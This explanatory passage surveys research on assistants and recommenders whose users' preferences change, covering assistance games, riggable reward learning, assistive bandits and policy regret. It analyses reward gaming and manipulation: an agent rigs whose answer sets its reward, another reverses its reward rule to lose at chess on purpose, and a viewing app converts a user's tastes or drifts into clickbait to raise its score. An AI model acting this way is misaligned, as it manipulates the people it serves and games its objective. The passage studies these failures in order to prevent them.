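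The objective also determines whether a question is worth asking. Suppose the app assigns equal probability to Mira having her original reward table and to her already having the one in which she loves the shouting show. Before it commits to a plan for all six evenings, it can ask her one free question, which she will answer truthfully.

| Objective | Best expected total without asking | Best expected total after asking | Value of the question |
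|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 26, from the shouting show | 26 | 0 |
| Initial reward | 10.5, from the drama series | 25.5 | 15 |

Under real-time reward, six evenings of the show earn 30 if Mira already loves it and, as before, 22 if she doesn't, while the series earns at most 21. The show is the better plan either way, so the app gains nothing by asking her. After one evening of the show, the app is certain of her current θ but has learned nothing about what she wanted before. Under initial reward, the show earns 30 if she already loved it and −18 if she didn't, in which case the series would earn 21, so her answer determines which plan is best.

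A model can let θ change without letting the agent influence it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human's preference may differ in every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Under this assumption, the paper's algorithms eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

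The 63% guarantee fails if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals for conveying them, and the human and assistant score 1 whenever the assistant identifies the right one. In hindsight, one fixed pair of policies would have succeeded in at least two-thirds of the rounds, because two signals can identify the two most common preferences. But the adversary can hold their expected success rate to a half, so their expected shortfall is at least a sixth of the number of rounds. The guarantee also doesn't cover a person whom an app influences, although that person is not an adversary and the app might do much better with them.

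### Inferring a preference that has changed

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice a change in preference that the user never states. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. Real conversations don't record such changes, and the team points out that one history can be consistent with several sequences of hidden states. Their generator therefore chose how each simulated user's preferences would change first, and then produced six months of conversation to match.

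The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, with histories averaging about 4,300 turns. Each question offers five replies, and the model must pick the one that suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference. To make the changes realistic, the team surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. Of their 470 planned life events, 17.5% moved two to five of six related preferences by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

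Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest accuracy of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Models could score below chance because the team kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. When wrong, the models chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. But their accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so much of the difficulty lay in finding any preference in such a long history.

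A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence about changes in users' preferences. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave the models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27.0% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively. An assistant could probably get such a statement in many cases by asking, "Do you still want me to answer that way?"

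The benchmark doesn't test whether a model would ask, because the model only chooses a reply. It also can't test whether a model recognises its own influence, since life events cause all the changes. Other recent work tends to cover one part of the problem. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) plans over beliefs about a user who may leave, but the user's type is fixed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's mistakes caused by hidden preferences and those caused by preference drift. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) treats a conversation as a POMDP in which the user's intent changes between turns, and its benchmark rewards only the last reply.

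Records of real behaviour are even harder to interpret. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyses 1,554 sustained patterns of engagement, each for one user and one category of content. In 77% of them the user kept returning to the category, and in 13% their interest faded. The benchmark treats repeated engagement as a sign of a stable preference, which is usually reasonable. But if a recommender selected what those users saw, its selections could have caused some of the repetition.

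### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. They describe a learning process ρ by the probability P(R | h, ρ) that it assigns to each candidate reward function R after a complete history h. The process is *unriggable* if, from every point in a run, the expected reward function

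Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

is the same for every policy π. This extends the test based on average beliefs, with an average of reward functions in place of an average of probabilities. If the result depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

A stronger property, *uninfluenceability*, requires the environment to determine which reward function is correct, or at least how probable each one is. The agent then learns about the reward function only by learning about the environment. If μ stands for a possible environment, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for which

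P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10, and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.

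If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking either one leads to each career with probability ½. But it is still influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". For each parent's answer to make the career they name certainly correct, banking and medicine would both have to be correct in the same environment, which is impossible.

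Armstrong and colleagues put this example in a small grid world, where the father is nearer than the mother and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. They compared the ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, for which the correct career is always the one the mother would name if asked. An agent that asks nobody gives each career a probability of ½.

| What the parents would say | Learning process | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own process | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
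|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Visits the mother, then takes the banker's reward | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the banker's reward | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

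In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say but has to hear it before the answer counts. In the second row, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids them, because a doctor's reward is harder to earn.

### What the theorems guarantee

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because if the environment determines the correct reward function, the agent's actions can't change what it expects that function to be on average.

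The converse holds only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is rich enough, as the set of all deterministic environments always is. However, the facts this construction relies on can be strange. For the child with two independent parents, if both would say "banker", the construction makes the correct reward function 1½ times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

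Since the two processes have the same expectations, they also have the same optimal behaviour. An unriggable agent can behave badly, so an uninfluenceable one can too. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess. The agent normally gets a reward if its side wins, but before the toss it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

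Riggable processes can lead to a more serious failure, in which the agent chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is correct. Under the banker reward function, asking the mother gives 9 and asking the father gives 10. Under the doctor reward function, asking the mother gives 0 and asking the father gives 1. Asking the father is better under both, but the agent asks the mother because her answer leads it to use the banker reward function and count 9, whereas the father's answer would lead it to use the doctor reward function and count 1.

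An optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this. For every riggable process, some replacement of the candidate reward functions makes the optimal agent do it, with the structure of the learning rule unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every riggable process fails this way with its original reward functions.

### Do changing preferences supply a settled fact?

An uninfluenceable process needs a fact about the person that doesn't depend on what the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function in an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence what that reward is. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If they tell it to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on,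 it again has no influence.

The app could likewise serve different versions of Mira's preferences. Her θ before the app's first recommendation is settled, but serving it can lead to reward lock-in. The θ she would have held under inaction is also settled, even if nobody can observe it. Natural-shifts reward uses this θ, but gives bad results in Derek's case. Her actual θ next month is not settled, because the app's recommendations help determine it. An ideally informed Mira might also have settled preferences, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could discover them.

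Even when a learning process is uninfluenceable, the app can still score higher by changing Mira's preferences. Designers could give the app a single fixed rule, which is to score each evening by the preferences Mira probably holds that evening. The app then has no reward function left to learn, so the process is uninfluenceable. But this rule is real-time reward, and converting Mira still scores higher over six evenings. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from an agent's overall reward function whether its learning process was riggable. Uninfluenceability protects Mira only if the designers treat her preferences as something to learn about, and exclude the app's own effects from what counts as the right answer.

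This protection makes the system harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, since the agent can affect what those people decide. So the designers would have to work out in advance what counts as evidence of Mira's wishes, and even what counts as asking her.

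## How can a machine help someone who is still learning what they like?

Mira's app can ask whether she likes documentaries, but if she has never watched one, she may not know. In the basic assistance game, the person knows her own θ and the machine has to learn it. When neither of them knows it, her requests depend on what she has tried and how well it went, so the app can't treat them as a direct guide to what she would enjoy most.

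### The multi-armed bandit

The standard model of learning by trial and error among a few options is the *multi-armed bandit*, which takes its name from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each round, a player pulls one of N arms and receives a random reward. Arm k has a mean reward μₖ, which never changes and which the player doesn't know. If μ\* is the highest mean and aₜ is the arm the player pulls in round t, the *regret* after T rounds is

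Σ (μ\* − μ_aₜ), summed from t = 1 to T.

Suppose Mira would enjoy 80% of documentaries and 40% of clips, and an evening is worth 1 if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't. Each clip then adds 0.4 to the regret. A player who explores too little may give up on documentaries after one dull evening, while one who never stops exploring keeps wasting evenings on clips.

A strategy is *consistent* if its average regret per round falls to zero in the long run. The best strategies do better, with total regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and no strategy can beat that rate on every bandit.

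### Dividing the player in two

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, divide the player into a person who sees the rewards and a robot that controls the arms. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms the robot has pulled so far and the rewards they gave.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls either that arm or another one.
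3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave. The robot doesn't see the reward.

The robot aims to minimise the pair's regret. In the *inverse bandit*, a passive version of the problem, an observer only tries to infer the mean rewards from the person's choices. If the robot knows how the person learns, it can find its best policy by planning over a hidden state made up of the mean rewards and whatever the person remembers.

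The robot can always match the person's own performance by pulling whatever she suggests. Doing better is harder because it never sees a reward.

### Following someone who knows and someone who is learning

Chan and colleagues first consider a person who knows which arm is best but sometimes slips. She suggests each arm i with a fixed probability fᵢ, which is highest for the best arm. The robot pulls the arm she has suggested most often so far. By Proposition 1, its total expected regret never exceeds

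Σ (μ\* − μᵢ) / (√f\* − √fᵢ)²,

where f\* is the probability that she suggests the best arm and the sum covers all the others. If she asks for documentaries 80% of the time and clips 20% of the time, the denominator is 0.2 and the bound is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, however long they continue. The robot goes wrong only while her slips are at least as numerous as her correct suggestions. The probability of this shrinks exponentially as the rounds pass, so the expected losses add up to a finite number.

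The same robot can fail forever with a person who is still learning (Proposition 4). Suppose Mira is a *greedy* learner, who always suggests the arm with the best average so far. She already knows that clips are worth 0.4 on average, and she asks to try a documentary. If she dislikes it, which happens with probability 0.2, her average for documentaries is 0 and she asks for a clip next. If the app breaks ties in favour of her latest request, it shows her the clip. She then asks for clips every evening, the app shows them, and she never corrects her mistake. The pair's expected loss is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 per evening, forever. The app counts each request for a clip as separate evidence, although all of them result from the one documentary she disliked.

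Proposition 2 shows how a different robot could help her. It applies to any *noisily greedy* person, meaning one who suggests the arm with the best average more often than any other arm. The robot reserves some rounds for trying each arm regardless of what she suggests, and makes these rounds rarer over time. For example, it could reserve rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, alternating between clips and documentaries. It would then reserve only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds, and in the rest it would pull the arm she has suggested most often.

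Because the robot never stops trying any arm, her averages converge to the true means. The best arm eventually becomes her most frequent suggestion, and the reserved rounds take up a vanishing share of the total, so the pair is consistent. The robot succeeds by making her try arms she would otherwise have given up on, which changes what she learns.

### A poor learner can be easy to help

A *win-stay-lose-shift* learner repeats an arm after a reward of 1 and switches to another arm at random after a reward of 0. Choosing alone, Mira would switch away from documentaries after 20% of them and from clips after 60%, so she would spend a quarter of her evenings on clips. Her regret would grow by 0.1 per evening forever.

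With the right robot, however, this learner can match the best regret possible in an ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 and 1 (Proposition 5). After the app shows her a documentary, she asks for another if she enjoyed it and for a clip if she didn't. Each request therefore reveals the previous reward exactly, so the robot can run the best bandit algorithm as though it had seen the rewards itself. It doesn't have to show her what she asks for.

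A more sensible learner would reveal less to the app. If she had enjoyed 20 documentaries, she would ask for another even after a dull evening, so the app wouldn't find out about the dull evening.

Proposition 6 makes the general point with *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one thing tells us about another. If N arms are equally likely to be the best and the robot pulls a wrong one with probability at most f, the person's choices must carry at least

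(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With 64 arms and an error rate of 10%, this is 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4 bits. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can guess correctly from limited evidence. (With two arms the bound is never above zero, so it tells us nothing.) The person also can't convey what she hasn't learned, so the robot has to give her enough experience of each arm.

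Later work has found similar limits. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, prove a trade-off between how much a learner explores and how well an observer can estimate the rewards. An efficient learner soon abandons the bad arms, so her choices reveal little about how bad they are. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover what the learner currently believes about the differences between arms, which may not match the true differences. Even this works only while she is still choosing between arms, because once she almost always picks the same one, many different beliefs would produce the same behaviour.

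*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a recommender that observes only whether a user accepts or rejects each suggestion. The user rejects an item only when her experience makes another item look clearly better. To find the best item with a probability of error δ, the recommender needs a number of interactions that grows in proportion to 1/δ, compared with log(1/δ) for a system that observes the rewards. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes 10 times as many interactions for the recommender and 1.5 times as many for the other system. The recommender needs more because it can't distinguish a well-founded rejection from one based on a few unlucky experiences.

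### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested assistance on bandits with four arms, rewards of 0 or 1, and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to play the robot for each of several simulated people and averaged the results over 100,000 runs. Besides win-stay-lose-shift, they used four learning strategies:

- *ε-greedy* usually picks the arm with the best average and occasionally picks at random.
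- *Thompson sampling* picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far.
- *Upper credible limit* (UCL) favours arms that might turn out to be good, and researchers use it as a model of human behaviour.
- The *Gittins index* is the optimal strategy for a bandit that never ends and discounts later rewards.

When each robot was trained for the learner it helped, four of the five learners did better than they did alone. Assisted win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of Gittins, the best unassisted strategy. The Gittins learner did slightly worse with help, which the team attributes to imperfect training of the robot.

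The team also measured how much a person's choices in the first five rounds revealed about the best arm. The more these choices revealed, the lower the assisted regret (a correlation of −0.82). This agrees with Proposition 6, although many of the strategies compared were variants of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, so they are not independent cases.

A robot with the wrong model of the learner often did harm. The table shows how much its help changed the total reward over 50 rounds.

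| Actual learner | Correct model | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Robot assumes Gittins | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| UCL | +2.43 | +1.76 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew her preferences and made only occasional mistakes left four of the five learners worse off than having no robot. The robot trained for ε-greedy learners was the safest choice because it helped every learner except the Gittins learner. All the learners were simple algorithms, so nobody yet knows whether this robot would help real people.

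In another version, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. It sees her choices only when it gives up its turn. The trained robots first *explored*, trying the arms so she could learn about them. They then *observed* which arm she chose and finally *exploited* what they had learned by pulling that arm themselves. Robots that assumed she already knew her preferences skipped the first stage.

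### Discovering a preference and acquiring one

These robots influence people. If someone ran a reward-learning method on Mira before and after her first ten documentaries, it would probably return different numbers, so her θ would have changed in the broad sense Carroll and colleagues use. But her earlier and later selves agree on what should count, because both want evenings she will enjoy. Her chance of enjoying a documentary was already 80% before she had seen any.

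We can say that Mira *discovers* a preference when experience shows her how much she would have enjoyed something all along, and *acquires* one when the experience itself makes her enjoy it more or less. She is only discovering her preferences if each arm's mean reward would be the same whichever arms the robot had pulled beforehand, as is always true in the assistive bandit. Real-time, initial and final reward therefore give the same total for any run, provided each uses the true rewards rather than Mira's beliefs about them at the time. The robot can't improve its score by changing the standard, so its only reason to influence her is to find arms that are better by a standard her earlier and later selves share.

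The app's objective also matters. If designers rewarded the app for showing whatever Mira requested, it would get a perfect score even in the example where she gives up on documentaries after one bad evening.

A small change to the bandit removes the shared standard. Suppose clips are always worth 0.4 to Mira, while her first ten viewings of the shouting show are worth 0 and every later one is worth 1. She is a greedy learner who asks for clips until she has a reason to prefer the show. The app uses the robot from Proposition 2, which plays clips in rounds 1, 9, 25 and so on, and the show in rounds 4, 16, 36 and so on.

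The tenth viewing comes in round 400, and after that she likes the show. By the 17th viewing, in round 1,156, her average for it is 7/17, or about 0.41, so she starts asking for it. In round 2,313 it becomes her most frequent request, and the app shows it almost every evening from then on. The average loss per evening approaches 0.4 by her original standard, under which every viewing is worth 0, and zero by her new one.

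Proposition 2's guarantee of consistency therefore fails for the original Mira. The proof relies on her averages settling on the true means, but the show no longer has a single true mean. The rounds that the app reserves for exploration convert her. A cautious app could stop after nine viewings, but in an ordinary bandit it would lose its guarantee of finding the best arm. If the app doesn't know which kind of bandit it faces, it can't both keep exploring and guarantee that it won't change her tastes.

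In this variant, a win-stay-lose-shift person would still reveal every reward. The robot would know exactly when she began to enjoy the show, but it could no longer use Proposition 5 to decide what to do, because the best arm depends on whether it is judged by her earlier or later preferences.

Some models apply this kind of change to a whole audience. In *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (2018), the more reward an option has produced, the more likely the next user is to prefer it. UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options whose average reward is high or uncertain, then has some chance of never earning a reward from the best option. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (2021) adds payments with which a platform can steer users towards an option. In *Influencing Bandits* (2024), the objective is to shape the population's preferences rather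 than to maximise reward.

### Correcting a bias or overruling a preference

The standard may also be unclear when the arms stay the same. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and exaggerates small probabilities, as described by cumulative prospect theory, a psychological theory. The robot sees which category of reward each pull produced, but not what it is worth. It infers values that would explain the person's choices, corrects them for the assumed bias, and pulls the arm that looks best by the corrected values.

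The experiments used two bandits, each with two arms and 300 rounds. When the riskier arm was better, the person earned a total of 81.98 alone and 84.12 with the robot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, the robot's help reduced the total from 161.41 to 159.18 because the person's caution had been useful.

These totals weight gains and losses equally, which assumes that loss aversion is a mistake about what is good for the person. But if a loss really hurts her twice as much as an equal gain pleases her, the robot is overruling a preference. Her choices can't show which is true, because she would choose the same arms in either case.

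*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) uses one method for both kinds of change. Its robot learns from data how people update an internal model, then plans actions that will change that model. In a study, it taught ten people to steer a robot arm that drifted to one side. At first it exaggerated the drift so they would notice it, and their control improved more than when they practised alone.

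In simulations, the team let the internal model represent the person's goals and preferences instead. A person wanted to move the gripper straight towards a cup, but this often failed, so the robot changed how the person preferred to move. The robot's only objective was to complete the task with little intervention, and changing the preference helped. The team notes that one could instead describe the person as having a fixed goal and changing only their subgoals. On that reading, the person discovers a better way to get the cup, but the method would work the same way if the robot were wrong about what they wanted.

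### Tests with people and language models

*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which 52 people played six slot machines for 30 rounds while different algorithms suggested which one to choose. The people made the final decision. As in the theory, how well an algorithm did alone was a poor guide to how well it did with a person. Alone, the UCB algorithm had an average regret of 23, and a version that explored less towards the end had 22. But people paired with the second version did better by 6 points than people paired with UCB. A much weaker algorithm, with a regret of 36 alone, helped people about as much as UCB did.

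People changed their choice to match the suggestion in only about 4% of rounds, or roughly once per game. The suggestions mainly affected what they chose later, so a designer who counted only immediately accepted suggestions would miss most of the influence. The machines' rewards were points rather than matters of taste, and they stayed fixed, so the experiment concerned discovery.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. It models shoppers who are initially unaware of most of their preferences. For some features, shoppers can state a preference when asked, but for others they first need examples or an explanation. In a study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, everyone asked for an example or explanation at least once. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

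The team then tested five language models on simulated shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. The models asked many questions but didn't explain technical features unprompted, so the shoppers never formed the preferences that depended on those explanations.

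Saracay and colleagues describe their users as constructing preferences, but each simulated shopper has a fixed target item that determines every preference in advance, so in the terms used here the shoppers discover their preferences. The study of real people doesn't show whether they constructed or discovered theirs, because it counted any stated preference as a success.

In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues train assistants to help with writing and drawing when users have only a vague idea of what they want. In training, each simulated user has a hidden tree of increasingly specific wishes, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. The assistant earns a point for each wish that the user discovers and loses up to one point for each reply that is too long. In a test with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with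 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model instructed to help people explore.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users can discover only wishes they were already disposed to have, whereas real users may form wishes entirely through the conversation. With a fixed tree, the assistant earns training reward only for finding wishes already in it. If the same reward counted every new wish of a real user, the assistant would earn as much for talking the user into a wish as for uncovering one.

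An experiment could help distinguish discovering preferences from changing them. Researchers could randomly assign people to see different examples first, then give everyone enough experience of all the options. If people were only discovering their preferences, the groups should end up with similar preferences on average. A lasting difference would suggest that the first examples had changed what people liked.

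## How should a learner be judged when its environment reacts to it?

Regret compares a learner's reward with that of the best fixed action. In an ordinary bandit, this has only one meaning because the arms' average rewards never change. When rewards depend on earlier actions, we can evaluate the fixed action either in the environment that the learner's actions produced or in the one that would have resulted from taking the fixed action throughout.

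### External regret and policy regret

Let xₜ be the learner's action in round t, and let uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be its reward, which may depend on every action so far. *External regret* is the loss relative to the best fixed action y, with the environment's actual behaviour held constant:

max_y E[ Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) ]

*Policy regret* also counts how the environment would have reacted to y:

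max_y Σ uₜ(y, …, y) − E[ Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) ]

The sums run over all T rounds, and the expectation is over the learner's random choices. The goal is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round approaches zero.

Researchers call the environment an adversary, even when it has no aims. An *oblivious* environment doesn't react, so uₜ depends only on xₜ and the two regrets are equal. An *adaptive* environment may react to the whole history. An *m-memory-bounded* environment reacts only to the current action and the m actions before it.

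Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) because they thought external regret loses much of its meaning in an adaptive environment. External regret compares the learner with someone who plays a fixed action y while the environment reacts to the learner's actions instead, which could never happen.

### Clickbait or quality

Suppose a website shows one item per round, and its reward depends on the current item and the previous one.

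| Previous item | Reward for clickbait | Reward for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 0.6 |
| Clickbait | 0.2 | 0 |

The environment has a memory of one. Ignoring the first round, three simple policies give these averages per round.

| Policy | Reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clickbait | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always quality | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Alternate between them | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

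If the site always shows clickbait, its readers are always disillusioned, and a quality item would earn 0 from them. The site therefore has no external regret, even though it would have earned 0.6 a round instead of 0.2 if it had shown only quality. If it always shows quality, it does have external regret, because its 0.6 is compared with the 1 that clickbait would earn if readers stayed trusting.

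No policy keeps both external regret and policy regret low here. Each quality item adds at least 0.2 to external regret, because clickbait in its place would have earned 0.4 more after quality and 0.2 more after clickbait. Each clickbait item adds at least 0.2 to policy regret on average. Clickbait after clickbait earns 0.4 less than steady quality would, and clickbait after quality earns 0.4 more but makes the next quality item earn 0.6 less. The two regrets therefore add up to at least 0.2T minus a small constant.

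This matters because standard algorithms come with guarantees about external regret. EXP3, a bandit algorithm, picks arms at random and favours those that have given high rewards. With k arms and T rounds, its external regret is at most √(7Tk ln k), even in an adaptive environment. For two arms and a million rounds, this is about 3,115. Each quality item adds at least 0.2 to the regret, so EXP3 would meet its guarantee by learning to show clickbait almost all the time, with at most about 15,600 quality items on average, or fewer than 2%.

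Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that a learner can lower its external regret either by getting more reward or by making the alternatives look worse. In their extreme example, the environment responds to one action by making every action as bad as possible in the next round. A learner that always takes this action has almost no external regret, although it gets almost no reward.

### Why unbounded memory defeats every learner

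We might hope for an algorithm with sublinear policy regret in every adaptive environment. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that none exists.

Suppose a learner plays action y in the first round with probability p > 0. Consider an environment where all actions give the same reward in the first round, and where every action in later rounds gives 0 if the first action was y and 1 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected total reward is p(T − 1) lower than that of always playing any action other than y. With two actions, any learner plays at least one of them first with probability ½ or more, so in some environment of this kind it loses at least 500 on average over 1,001 rounds. Its external regret is still zero, because all actions give the same reward within each round.

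The learner can't tell in advance which first action is the harmful one, and it can't undo its choice. A permanent change in someone's tastes creates the same problem. If one evening of the shouting show permanently changes Mira's tastes, that evening affects all her later ratings, so her reactions have unbounded memory. An app that knew how her tastes change could still plan well, but no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret for every user who might change permanently.

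*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) avoids the impossibility result by limiting the size of the environment's reactions instead of its memory. The environment may depend on its entire history, but its total sensitivity to that history can be at most proportional to √T. This assumption suits an app that barely affects its users. If a change in Mira's tastes altered her ratings by a fixed amount every evening, the total effect would grow in proportion to T and eventually exceed the limit.

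### Playing in blocks

When memory is bounded, Arora, Dekel and Tewari can turn an ordinary guarantee about external regret into one about policy regret. Their method divides the rounds into blocks of length τ:

1. At the start of a block, the original algorithm picks an action.
2. The learner plays this action in every round of the block.
3. The algorithm receives the block's average reward, as though the block had been a single round.

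If τ is greater than m, the previous block stops affecting the environment after the first m rounds. From then on, the environment reacts exactly as if the learner had always played the current action, so the block's average reward reflects the environment that the action produces, apart from those first m rounds.

On the website, blocks of three rounds are long enough to change what the algorithm learns. After a quality block, another quality block averages 0.6 per round, while a clickbait block averages (1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.47. After a clickbait block, a quality block averages 0.4 and another clickbait block averages 0.2. Quality is now better in both cases, so an algorithm with low external regret over blocks learns to show it.

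If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the block version has policy regret of at most

τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the original algorithm's regret, multiplied by τ because each of its choices now lasts τ rounds. The second term covers the m unreliable rounds in each block. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. When R(J) grows like J^q, the best block length makes policy regret grow like T^{1/(2−q)}.

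For EXP3, q = ½, so external regret of order √T becomes policy regret of order T^{2/3}. On the website, with a million rounds, the formula gives a block length of about 47 rounds. Policy regret is then at most about 42,700, or 0.043 per round, compared with nearly 0.4 per round for a site that shows almost nothing but clickbait.

The method also works when the actions are points in a continuous region. For convex losses, it turns a starting guarantee of order T^{3/4} into policy regret of order T^{4/5}. The learner doesn't need to know m, but the guarantee holds only when blocks are longer than m.

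### Can a learner do better than T^{2/3}?

Arora, Dekel and Tewari didn't know whether another method could improve on T^{2/3}. The answer came from bandits with *switching costs*, where the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it changes arms. This is a special case of a memory of one, since the extra loss depends only on the current and previous actions.

Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, illustrate the difficulty with an example in which the losses of two arms follow the same random walk, but one arm is always slightly better. A learner that stays on one arm sees only the walk and learns nothing about the gap, so it has to switch to find out which arm is better.

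Suppose there are T = 1,000,000 rounds and one arm gives 0.01 more reward per round than the other. Detecting that gap against random steps of size 1 takes roughly 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, and the learner loses 1 per switch, or roughly 10,000 in total. If it switches too little and stays on the worse arm, it also loses 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, which is T^{2/3}.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that the lowest regret any learner can guarantee with switching costs is of order k^{1/3}T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors. Since switching costs are one kind of bounded-memory environment, no algorithm can achieve a better power of T for all such environments. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) gives the exact rate, which is lower by a factor of log^{2/3}(2 + T/k), so simple blocks are slightly worse than optimal. Gan's algorithm switches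 at random times within each block and gives more weight to observations near a switch, since they are more informative about how the arms differ.

If the learner could see what every arm would have paid in each round, it could reduce its regret with switching costs to order √T. But Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, show that even then it can't guarantee regret below order T^{2/3} against memory-one environments in general. In their construction, each round's loss depends on the quality of the previous action, plus a charge for switching, so seeing every action's loss in a round doesn't reveal what those losses would have been after a different previous action. Similarly, a recommender that knew how Mira would rate every video tonight still wouldn't know how she would have rated them if it had shown her something else last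 night.

### When the other side is learning too

In the website example, the learner could not have both low external regret and low policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some bounded-memory environments, every sequence of actions with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other.

They argue that such environments may be rare in practice, because the other party usually pursues its own interests instead of trying to give the learner high regret. They study a repeated game in which two players have fixed payoffs and use learning algorithms with low external regret. The algorithms must also be *stable*, meaning that changing the other player's last m actions would only slightly change the algorithm's action probabilities. EXP3 is stable in this sense. Changing its opponent's last m actions in every round would shift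 its probabilities by a total of at most about m√T over a game of T rounds.

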